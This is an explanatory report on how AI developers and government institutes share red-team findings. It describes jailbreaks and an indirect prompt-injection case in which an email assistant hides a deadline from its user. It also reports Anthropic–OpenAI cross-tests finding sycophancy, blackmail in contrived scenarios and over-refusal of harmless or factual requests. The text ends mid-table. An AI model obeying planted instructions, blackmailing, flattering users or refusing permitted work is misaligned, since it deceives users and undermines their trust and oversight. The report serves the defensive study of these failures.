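# Confidential sharing of AI red-team findings among developers and government institutes

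## What red-team findings are and why developers might share them privately

AI red-teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to learn how it fails. The name comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. The targets are mostly large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the agents that companies build on them to read email, write code or place orders for a user. Developers safeguard these systems by training models to refuse certain requests and by running classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its safeguards should have stopped.

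Developers have their own red teams and hire outside firms. University researchers and hobbyists competing for prize money do similar work, as do two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

Anyone who finds a way to make a model misbehave has to decide whom to tell. Publishing the finding informs attackers as well as defenders, while keeping it secret leaves other developers exposed to anyone else who discovers the same method. A third option is a restricted channel, which passes findings to named recipients, usually rival developers or government testers, under agreed limits on use and onward disclosure. This is meant to help defenders without helping attackers, but it works only if competitors give each other useful material, and it does not help defenders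 who are not on the list.

### The parts of a finding

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker never talks to the AI assistant but plants instructions in something it will read. A user asks an email assistant whether anything urgent has come in. One message in the inbox is from an attacker and contains instructions for the assistant. The assistant follows them by marking an email about a critical deadline as read and giving the user an ordinary-looking summary that leaves the deadline out.

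The weakness here is that the assistant obeys text it should only have read. Disclosing that this weakness exists gives attackers little help, since security researchers have discussed the problem for years, and the main damage is to the developer's reputation. But if the weakness is new, or the red team has found a dangerous capability, such as the ability to give real help with building a weapon, even disclosing that it exists can be an information hazard, meaning true information that makes harm easier once it spreads.

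The artifacts are the material behind the finding, here the planted message, the assistant's responses, the transcripts and any test set the red team builds from them. They are the easiest part to misuse, because someone with no skill can copy a working prompt. Defenders also want them most, since a developer can replay them against its next model or train on them. The method is the general recipe for writing new prompts. It takes more skill to use but stays useful longer, because blocking one prompt does not block the method. Dziemian and colleagues found several templates that worked across many models and described them only in outline, to prevent misuse.

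Severity covers how often an attack works, on which models, and how much damage it does. Attackers can use a table of success rates by model to find the easiest target, and customers can use it to choose a competitor. Gray Swan (2025), a security company that runs red-teaming contests, published such a table for 22 models but kept seven anonymous at their developers' request.

The remaining part of a finding is the fix, which can be risky to disclose because attackers can practise against a defence once they know how it works. Dziemian and colleagues point out that newer attacks have easily beaten defences whose designers had reported an attack success rate of zero. A good fix is also expensive to develop, and sharing it would spare a rival that expense. So the fix is probably the part that a developer has the strongest commercial reason to keep to itself, even where the security reason is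 weak.

### Sharing, reporting and disclosure

People often use "information sharing" to mean any transfer of safety information out of a company. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) tries to clarify the vocabulary. The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit that runs a voluntary sharing agreement among its members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

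In the Forum's terms, information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It usually runs in both directions and doesn't require a particular event to trigger it. It depends on trust, and the Forum warns that its value "erodes quickly" if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive losses or lawsuits. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to a designated authority that a defined event has occurred. The duty to report generally comes from law, though companies may also report voluntarily. The Forum adds a third category, incident response, which is more an operation than a flow of information and consists of containing an incident and recovering from it.

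Most red-team findings fall under the first heading, because nobody outside the test has been harmed yet. The Frontier Model Forum wants near-misses and early-warning signals to go through voluntary channels as well, and it wants lawmakers to ensure that using such a channel does not accidentally trigger a duty to report. Otherwise, it argues, companies will rationally limit what they share. The argument is plausible, but the Forum is an interested party, since its members would benefit from the protection. A regulator could reply that a company might use the voluntary channel to keep a serious event out of the mandatory one. The Forum's answer is to define reportable events precisely, but the dispute would then be over the definition. Two days after the brief, the Forum stated in slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

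Coordinated disclosure, a practice from software security that the Forum's brief does not cover, differs from both. The finder tells the affected developer first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay, whereas material in a sharing channel may never become public. The practice also assumes that the finder can identify the affected developer. That is easy enough for a bug in one company's browser but often not for a language model, because the same attack may work on several companies' products.

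### Why a rival's finding is worth having

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provided the best-known early evidence for this. The researchers automatically generated attacks on small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, then tried them on commercial systems whose internals they couldn't access. The attacks succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% against Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% against Anthropic's Claude. They may have worked so well on the GPT models because Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Before publishing, the researchers sent preliminary results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, in effect making a coordinated disclosure to all four affected developers.

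Those percentages describe models that the companies replaced long ago. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a larger test, a public competition that Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. UK AISI was the main sponsor, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the co-sponsors. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models whose names they could not see. Each model played an agent with simulated tools in 44 scenarios. The attackers tried, for instance, to make a medical clerk reveal another patient's records or a sales agent charge an illegal price for insulin. UK AISI and its US counterpart helped with the judging. The prize pool was $171,800.

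The participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Every model failed repeatedly on every target behaviour. Gray Swan reported per-conversation success rates of 1.47% for the most robust model and 6.49% for the least robust. An attacker can improve these odds by trying again and by starting from attacks that have already worked. When the researchers replayed 4,700 of the better attacks against 19 models, most models broke their rules in nearly all the scenarios within ten to a hundred tries, including models that were not in the competition.

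The researchers also tested attacks that had beaten one model on the others. Attacks that had beaten a robust model tended to beat weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* therefore warns of a risk of correlated failures, in which one attack compromises many products at once.

Dziemian and colleagues measured this pattern in 2026 using a second competition, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to cause the harm and hide its traces from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on those 13 models and two others. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. Attacks rarely worked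 in the opposite direction. Of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* interprets the data the same way.

The exact figures are less reliable than the direction of transfer, which appeared in both competitions even though they used different models and scenarios. The replay included only 44 attacks on Opus 4.5. Participants could reuse a successful attack on other models during the contest, which inflates apparent transfer. They also saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

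If this holds generally, the developer with the most robust model has the findings that other developers most need but gets little back, because weaker developers' attacks will mostly fail against its model. The general case for sharing findings with competitors is therefore strong, but the gains are uneven.

The two competitions also differed in who received the attacks. In 2025, the rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* required participants to keep their successes private until 30 days after the event, while the co-sponsoring developers got the full attack dataset. A sponsor could therefore study what had worked on its rivals' models. In 2026, each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and only UK AISI and CAISI received everything. The public got the testing environment and 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on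 any closed model. Unless the organisers shared the replay results separately, another company with a vulnerable model did not receive the 44 attacks on Opus 4.5, though by the researchers' own measurement those would have been among the most useful to it. Dziemian and colleagues do not explain the restriction, but commercial sensitivity and a wish to limit access to potent attacks are obvious guesses.

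### The incentive to hold back

Economists worked on a version of this problem twenty years earlier, when the US government was urging companies to pool what they knew about computer break-ins through industry bodies called Information Sharing and Analysis Centers. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two firms. Firm *i* chooses its security spending *x<sub>i</sub>* so as to minimise

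*P<sub>i</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>*, *θ<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>*) · *L<sub>i</sub>* + *x<sub>i</sub>*

where *L<sub>i</sub>* is the loss from a breach, *P<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of one, and *θ<sub>j</sub>* is the fraction of its security knowledge, from 0 to 1, that the other firm passes on. A firm gets safer by spending more itself or by receiving more from its partner.

If an outside body sets and enforces the fraction of its knowledge that each firm shares, each firm's total expected cost always falls in the general version of the model, though security can go up or down. In the simplest version, shared knowledge protects a firm as well as its own spending does. The following example applies the paper's formula to invented numbers. Two firms that would each have spent 10 alone, and that now share half of what they learn, each spend about 6.7. Half of the partner's 6.7 supplies the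 missing 3.3, so both are as secure as before at two-thirds of the cost.

When each firm chooses what fraction of its knowledge to share, the only equilibrium is that both share nothing. Sharing has no direct cost in this model, but when firm 1 shares more, firm 2 spends less on its own security. Firm 2 then has less knowledge to share back, which leaves firm 1 worse off. Gordon and colleagues assume that a firm gains nothing when its rival suffers a breach. If a rival's breach brings in customers, a firm has even more reason not to share. They suggest charging each firm for the other firms' actual losses, less a fixed subsidy, so that it takes those losses into account. Someone would have to measure those losses, which seems very difficult for AI misuse.

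Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, are more hopeful. In their model, firms also compete on price, and better security raises demand for their products. Sharing and investment then reinforce each other, and when one firm does more, the other does too. Sharing is worth more when the products are close substitutes, so fierce competition alone is no reason to expect firms to withhold information. The model does include a cost of leakage. They also note that in January 2003 Next Generation Software Services broke with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, claiming that CERT had passed the firm's vulnerability reports to third parties.

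The two models differ on whether a company responds to a rival's finding by cutting its own red-teaming, because someone else has done the work, or by matching the rival's effort, because customers now expect more. Neither model is about AI, and the answer could be different for different parts of a finding. A test set can replace work the recipient would have done, while knowledge of a new weakness may well create work.

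This example uses invented numbers to show how repeated exchanges can affect sharing. Passing on a finding lowers a firm's payoff by 2, through staff time and lost advantage, and raises its rival's by 5. The table gives the firm's own payoff from one exchange.

| | Rival shares | Rival withholds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Firm shares | 3 | −2 |
| Firm withholds | 5 | 0 |

In a single exchange, the firm gains 2 by withholding its findings, whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both withhold and end with 0, although both would have had 3 if they had shared.

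Suppose instead that the exchange repeats without a known end, and that each firm stops sharing for good once the other has held back. Let *w* be the weight a firm puts on the next round relative to the present one, which reflects both its patience and its confidence that there will be a next round. Continued sharing is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, which equals 3/(1 − *w*). Withholding brings 5 now and nothing afterwards. A firm therefore does at least as well by sharing when 3/(1 − *w*) is at least 5, which means *w* must be at least 0.4. In general, the threshold is what a firm loses by sharing divided by what the other firm gains, here 2/5. This is a standard result about repeated games and does not come from Gordon and colleagues, who model firms that meet only once.

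Legal risk raises the cost of sharing. If lawyers must review every transfer, and the firm fears that a plaintiff or an antitrust authority may use the material against it, the cost might rise from 2 to 3.5, which would raise the threshold from 0.4 to 0.7. At a cost of 5, no degree of patience is enough. A law that removes the fear can therefore lead firms to share without being paid to, provided that the cost was what stopped them.

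A firm cannot easily see what its rival has kept back, and if withholding goes unnoticed for one extra round, the threshold rises from 0.4 to about 0.63. Lopsided transfer between models is a bigger obstacle. Suppose the leader's findings are worth 5 to the follower, while the follower's are worth only 1 to the leader. The leader then gives up 2 to gain 1 in every round. Patience cannot make that attractive, and legal protection can do so only if it reduces the leader's loss from sharing to below 1. Otherwise, the leader needs another reason to take part, such as pressure from a government customer or fear that a disaster at another company would bring regulation on all of them.

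### When publication does better

The example so far contains only two firms, but publication would also benefit university researchers, smaller developers and companies that build products on other people's models. Using invented numbers again, publication would be worth 10 to them in total. Attackers who read it would cause harm of 15 while the weakness is open and 4 once developers have repaired it.

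Sharing a finding only within the closed circle gives the rival a benefit of 5 and has a downside of 2, for a net gain of 3. Publishing before the repair yields 3 + 10 − 15, or −2, so sharing within the circle is better. Publishing after the repair yields 3 + 10 − 4, or 9, which is much better than keeping the finding in the circle. This is the familiar argument for coordinated disclosure, but because attacks can transfer between models, the repair has to cover every model the attack can beat. Some of those may be open-weight models, and developers can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

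The comparison also assumes that findings don't leak from the circle. If an unrepaired finding has a chance *p* of leaking to attackers, the circle's expected value falls to 3 − 15*p*. Once *p* exceeds one third, immediate publication is the less bad option, because a leak informs attackers but not outside defenders. A channel with more members spreads each finding further and probably leaks more often.

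The firms in the circle have little reason to run this calculation. The 10 goes to outsiders, including the academic researchers who build and test safeguards, and much of the 15 would fall on the public. Acting in their own interest, the firms may withhold a finding long after the repair, or publish a flattering result too soon. They can also publish part of a finding and keep the rest private. Success rates and a testing environment can be very useful to an outside researcher and of rather little use to an attacker, while a working prompt that beats the strongest model is useful to both.

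## Sharing between developers through the Frontier Model Forum

The closest real counterpart to that closed circle is an agreement among the members of the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its mandate was to set up secure ways for companies, governments and others to exchange information about AI risks, but the members took twenty months to sign an agreement. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (28 March 2025), the members' technical experts and lawyers spent about a year working out what the firms could exchange and what legal protections they needed.

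In the meantime, the Forum made sure that the right researchers at other firms heard about several jailbreaking vulnerabilities Anthropic had published and threat intelligence reports OpenAI had published. Both companies were publishing the material anyway, so they gave up very little by taking part. The agreement goes further because it lets members share information in confidence.

Nearly everything outsiders know about how developers share information through the Frontier Model Forum comes from the Forum itself. It published a progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, in February 2026 and a brief on sharing and incident reporting in May.

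### What the agreement covers

Members may share three kinds of information. The first, *vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws*, covers defects that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended functioning, and includes most red-team findings. The Forum's examples are jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (crafted to make a model go wrong), data poisoning (an attacker corrupting the material a model learns from) and other attempts to get round safeguards.

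*Threats* are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or to manipulate it. A member might share what it knows about who made an attempt and how, or technical traces that would help another firm recognise the attackers.

*Capabilities of concern* are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm. They include helping to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and acting autonomously. A finding can belong in this category even if no safeguard failed.

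One test can produce more than one kind of finding. Suppose a red team gets past a model's refusals and discovers that the model knows far more about a dangerous pathogen than anyone expected. The team has found both a vulnerability (the jailbreak) and a capability of concern (the knowledge of the pathogen). The firm may be willing to share the jailbreak but much less willing to share the pathogen result, because rivals would learn from it how strong an unreleased model is.

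What counts as a threat is less clear. Read literally, the definition covers attacks on models, which would exclude using a working model to defraud people. Yet OpenAI's threat intelligence reports are largely about that sort of misuse, and the Forum was circulating them before the agreement existed. Members have also used the Forum to share information about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. So either members interpret the definition broadly or they share some information outside the agreement.

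The Frontier Model Forum has deliberately kept the agreement's scope narrow and wants it to address major risks to national security and public safety, including CBRN weapons and advanced cyberattacks. In its May brief, the Forum argues that a short list of risks lets it bring together the teams at each company who are building defences against them. It also warns that schemes with vague mandates can overwhelm participants with low-value reports.

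This seems sensible, but it excludes much of what red teams find. A jailbreak that produces insults would probably not qualify. The email assistant that hid a deadline from its user is a harder case, because the flaw is clearly exploitable but a missed deadline does not endanger national security. A member would presumably share that attack only if it also worked on agents with more dangerous powers.

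### What a recipient may do with the information

Recipients may use shared information only for the nine purposes that the Forum listed in May 2026.

| Permitted use | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improving systems that detect threats, and building profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Changing safety-specific development practices, for instance by generating synthetic training data to close a known gap |
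| Incident response | Preparing procedures and countermeasures for particular threats in advance |
| Model evaluations | Building benchmarks and red-teaming exercises that look for safety and security risks |
| Safeguards | Strengthening defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Research that promotes responsible development and enables independent evaluations of capability and safety |
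| Safety guidance | Writing internal policies, governance frameworks and compliance procedures on safety and security |
| Monitoring and detection | Improving systems that notice anomalous behaviour, unauthorised access or possible misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Finding and repairing weaknesses in the recipient's own systems |

Several of these overlap, and together they allow almost everything a defender would want to do with an artifact. For a jailbreak, the important ones are evaluations, safeguards, vulnerability assessments and safe development. They let a recipient test a rival's prompts against its own model, keep the prompts in a permanent test set, train a classifier to catch them and train the next model to refuse them. The provision on synthetic data is particularly useful because a developer can generate thousands of variations on a few real prompts and train on those.

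Because the list is exhaustive, a recipient presumably may not quote a rival's failures in a sales pitch or use its transcripts to make a model more capable. The list also doesn't include publishing the material or passing it to a customer, a university or a government, although someone could read the words about independent evaluations broadly enough to cover an outside tester.

It is hard to police the purposes for which a company uses shared material internally. A recipient may use the material to write a better test of dangerous biological knowledge, but the same test will also show how good its model is at biology, which is useful for product development. An engineer who has read a competitor's transcripts cannot forget what they reveal about the competitor's model. One remedy would be to limit access to the safety team, but the Forum has not said whether the agreement requires that.

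### One jailbreak, from discovery to repair

The Forum has never described how a single finding moved through the channel, so this example is hypothetical. A red team at Company A finds a jailbreak that reliably gets the company's newest model to answer questions about chemical weapons. Company B, another member, sells a model with the same weakness and doesn't know it.

A first decides whether to share. It is documented that participation is voluntary and that jailbreaks and chemical threats are within scope, but the rest of this stage is inference. A would probably want to fix its own model, or at least start to, before telling anyone, and its lawyers would probably review whatever it planned to send. That could take a day or several months, and B's users remain exposed in the meantime.

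A then puts the material together. The Forum has confirmed that members may share artifacts as well as descriptions, so A could send the working prompts. It is unclear whether A would also include the success rate, the model's responses or its own fix. A has a good reason to leave out the responses, because they would contain the chemical information itself and B could reproduce the weakness without them.

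The package now goes through what the Forum describes as legal and technical infrastructure for secure, confidential exchange. The Forum has documented that this infrastructure exists but not how it works, so outsiders don't know whether the Forum keeps a central copy, whether A can tell B without telling the other four members, or whether B learns that the jailbreak came from A. Anonymity could matter because a firm may be more willing to report an embarrassing failure if it isn't named.

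Once B receives the material, the permitted uses cover everything it needs to do. Its safety team might replay the prompts and find that a third of them work. It could then add them to its tests, generate variations, retrain a classifier and check that the new version doesn't wrongly refuse chemistry students' questions. The Forum says these steps are permitted, but their order and the assumption that B would take them are based on how developers usually repair safeguards.

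B may well find that a slightly altered prompt gets past its new classifier. A would want to know, because its own fix may have the same weakness. B might tell A, but nothing in the public record suggests that it has to.

### What has passed through the channel

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. It gave security vulnerabilities, jailbreak repositories and "enhanced safety protocols" as examples. By May, it was claiming that the sharing had led to concrete improvements across member firms.

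The repositories are the most informative item because a repository is a collection, so at least one member has apparently shared a number of attacks, not just an occasional warning. The safety protocols are harder to interpret. If the phrase means working defences, members are sharing the part of a finding that they have the strongest commercial reason to keep to themselves, and the agreement is working better than the economic models predict. The phrase could also mean a written procedure for handling reports, which would be much weaker evidence that the agreement is working.

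The Forum has also used the agreement to develop its own resources on dual-use prompts in cybersecurity and biology. A dual-use prompt is a request that could come from a legitimate user or an attacker, such as a question about how a virus enters a cell. The resources include documents on emerging practice for model outputs and related evaluation datasets.

Dual-use prompts are a good subject for joint work among Forum members. A developer can handle such a prompt wrongly by helping an attacker or by refusing a vaccine researcher, and it loses customers if it is stricter than its rivals. A common test set at least shows members which prompts they handle differently.

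In February, the Forum said it hoped to share more about these resources later in the year. It also planned to use the channel for tools that would benefit the wider field but carry information hazards that make them too sensitive to release publicly. It has not made clear whether the dual-use datasets are among those tools.

### What outsiders cannot check

The Forum is the only source for most of these claims. It has not published the text of the agreement, how many findings members have exchanged, how many members have contributed any, or how long recipients take to fix a weakness after hearing about it. The time to fix a weakness would be the most direct measure of whether the channel works.

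It is also unclear whether members have any obligations to each other. The Forum describes a voluntary agreement that "enables" signatories to share, which suggests that sharing is optional. On that reading, a company could receive information from other signatories without contributing any and still comply. The announcement, the progress update and the May brief do not mention audits of how recipients use the material or penalties for misusing it. The contract may well cover both, since the members' lawyers spent a year on it.

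Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, since the Forum can't publish a jailbreak repository to prove that it has one. But an attacker would learn almost nothing from the total number of findings shared in a year, the number of members that contributed at least one, or the median time from notice to repair. A likelier objection to publishing these figures is that they could embarrass members, especially if the counts were low. Members need some of the same figures to notice a firm that is withholding findings. The Forum also has not disclosed whether each member can see what the others contribute.

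One could instead judge the agreement by whether its members' models become similarly robust, as might be expected if the firms pool their findings. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety non-profit FAR.AI, reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI withstood its tests while one from Google did not. This is only weak evidence that the agreement does little, because the Google model was older than the other two. Nobody outside the Forum knows, either, whether Google had received relevant findings or how its model would have done without them.

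### Plans for a larger circle

In February 2026, the Forum announced that it would pilot voluntary sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. In May, it added that it was exploring what it could appropriately share with governments. xAI and all the Chinese developers are not members, so an attack that every member has blocked may still work on several of the world's most capable models.

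However, adding members raises the risk of leaks and may bring in developers with weaker models, who could receive more than they contribute. How much they contribute would depend on whether the attacks they share also work on stronger models. Attacks that beat weaker models in the 2026 competition rarely worked on the most robust ones, but the attacks that Zou and colleagues built on small open models in 2023 often worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Existing members might accept an unequal exchange, in effect subsidizing the newcomers, to protect the industry's reputation.

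In late June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's overview page, *FMF Information Sharing*, listed nothing newer than the May brief. There has been no public sign since then that a non-member or a government has joined the agreement.

The Forum has produced a common scale for judging how bad a jailbreak is. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) describes version 1.0 of the Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework, released in November. The framework scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four components, including how much capability the attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak applies and how easy it is to deploy. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which software companies use to rank security flaws. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December.

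The first version seems to cover only cybersecurity, since Kumari describes its aim in *AI jailbreak* as a common measure of attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic had earlier published its own draft severity framework, which it was developing with the partners in its Glasswing cybersecurity project.

A shared scale could remove one obstacle to sharing, disagreement over how severe a finding is. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers listen to outside reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these developers before release, so he is describing how they treat someone they already know. Rival companies could easily have the same arguments with each other.

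In the hypothetical case, B could use a score to decide how urgently to treat A's jailbreak. B would still have to score the attack itself, because an attack that yields expert help from A's model may yield very little from a weaker one. A high score also wouldn't oblige B to fix anything by a particular date.

Such obligations might instead come from a new safety standards body. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies are planning one without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it is modeled on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. FINRA can fine and expel its members. A body with similar powers could require the sharing that the Forum's agreement seems only to permit,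 but it is too early to know whether the founders want it to handle red-team findings.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Two Forum members, OpenAI and Anthropic, tried a different arrangement in the summer of 2025, a few months after signing the agreement. Each ran its internal safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their findings on 27 August. Outsiders can therefore examine this exchange in a way they can't examine the Forum's.

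*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise, which took place in June and early July. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. OpenAI (2025) tested the two Claude models and compared the results with those for the same four OpenAI models. Each company used the other's public API and relaxed some of its own external filters so that the tests could run. The companies shared their results with each other before publication to reduce the risk of serious misunderstandings.

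Anthropic mainly studied how the models tended to behave in difficult situations. A Claude-based agent played the users and invented the surroundings, and another copy of Claude scored the conversations, usually without being told which model was being tested. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with plainly harmful requests more readily than the researchers expected. On most of the tests, o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, in some cases going along with a simulated user's apparent delusions. o3 was the most likely to refuse harmless requests, though it did so in only about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

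o3 did not do as well in every test. Bowman and colleagues also ran a second automated auditor, which chose its own lines of attack, 50 times on each model, and o3 did no better than the Claude models. In contrived scenarios that gave models a motive for blackmail, o3 used blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. The researchers had to modify the scenarios for these two models, so the figures are not comparable with those for the others.

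OpenAI's tests covered jailbreaks, conflicting instructions, factual errors and scheming, meaning deceptive or otherwise misaligned behaviour under pressure. The main jailbreak test used 60 forbidden questions, each in roughly 20 variations, for about 1,200 prompts. The two Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did clearly worse. After checking many of the failures by hand, OpenAI's researchers concluded that most of the gap between Claude and their own reasoning models came from mistakes by the automated grader. The grader had trouble recognising a refusal when the model steered the user towards something harmless instead of flatly declining, and it made this mistake more often with Claude.

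The researchers found the grading mistake because they had the transcripts. If OpenAI had sent Anthropic only the scores, Anthropic might have spent time fixing an apparent weakness that was largely due to the grader. This is a reason for any sharing arrangement to include artifacts such as transcripts along with the scores.

With web search off, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of factual questions. On one of these tests, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but also more false ones. To test for scheming, OpenAI put each model through 13 simulated tasks 100 times and found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

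Both companies warned readers not to make precise comparisons. Anthropic used a text-only set-up that it had designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of the conversations. OpenAI's red-teamers had developed many of their attacks against OpenAI's own models, and the company then reused them on Claude. Claude did well on conflicting instructions, slightly outperforming o3, but this may be partly because nobody had tailored the attacks to Claude, as a determined attacker would.

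The exchange also required less trust than the Forum's channel does, because the models were already on the market and both companies knew the results would be published. That may be why the exchange survived a serious dispute. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* notes that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier the same month, alleging that OpenAI's programmers had broken Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models.

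The published reports included the results and much of the method but left out the most hazardous material. Bowman and colleagues removed the dangerous details from the transcripts they printed, so readers learn that GPT-4.1 gave advice on a biological weapon but not what the advice was. OpenAI printed some of its attack prompts in full, mostly on much less dangerous subjects. By the time the reports appeared, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which it described as more resistant to misuse.

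It is harder to tell how much the companies learned. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities, so the tests seem to have mostly confirmed problems OpenAI already knew about. Anthropic said OpenAI's results taught it about limitations in its own models. Both companies pointed to improvements in their newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but neither attributed those improvements to the exchange.

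Bowman and colleagues expected direct exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they require a lot of organisation and familiarity with another developer's models. They thought that releasing test materials openly would reach more developers with less effort, and Anthropic had begun doing so with several of its own tests. A confidential channel is still better for an unfixed jailbreak that works on several companies' models. OpenAI suggested standardising the testing software to make future exchanges easier, and thought that independent evaluators such as CAISI and UK AISI could be particularly helpful with that.

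## Sharing with government testers in the United States and Britain

OpenAI had a good reason to suggest CAISI and UK AISI as helpers, since both already test models from several competing developers and sell none of their own. A developer can show them an embarrassing weakness without revealing it to a rival. It also gets the attention of government specialists in cyberattacks, weapons and intelligence, whom it would struggle to hire. But a finding may never get beyond the developer and the government.

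### The institutes and their agreements

UK AISI, a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, dates from November 2023. It had evaluated more than 30 leading models by the end of 2025, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. CAISI belongs to NIST, which is part of the US Commerce Department. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report of November 2026, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. By October 2026 the US government had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it signed its known agreements with developers under its earlier names.

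Both institutes depend on developers' voluntary cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the American institute on 29 August 2024, the first such agreements in the United States. Under the terms outlined in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to major new models before and after their release and work with the companies on research into measuring and reducing risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the memoranda as not legally binding, so a company could presumably withhold a model from the institute without breaking any law.

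The agreements continued after the change of president in 2025, though the new administration renegotiated them to fit its AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary's instructions to CAISI. Neither side has said when it did so. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson confirmed that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

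The new agreements also provide for testing before and after release. NIST says their purposes include improving products and giving the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and the state of international competition. A developer that takes part therefore gets its safeguards tested and also shows the government how capable its unreleased models are.

xAI's agreement is significant because xAI doesn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum. CAISI can test its models and report weaknesses to it, which the Forum's members cannot do through their own agreement. UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day in May, covering high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and had expanded its work with Google DeepMind the previous December.

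These public descriptions don't establish who may do what with a result. *US to evaluate upcoming models* noted in May 2026 that the administration did not disclose the details of its agreements. Outsiders don't know whether CAISI needs a developer's permission to publish a finding or to warn another company about it.

### What developers hand over

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic let government testers see much more than an ordinary attacker, who sees only the finished product. The companies described this access on 12 September in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI's description of this access concerns its work with UK AISI, while Anthropic's covers both institutes.

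| Material | OpenAI | Anthropic | Use to a tester |
|---|---|---|---|
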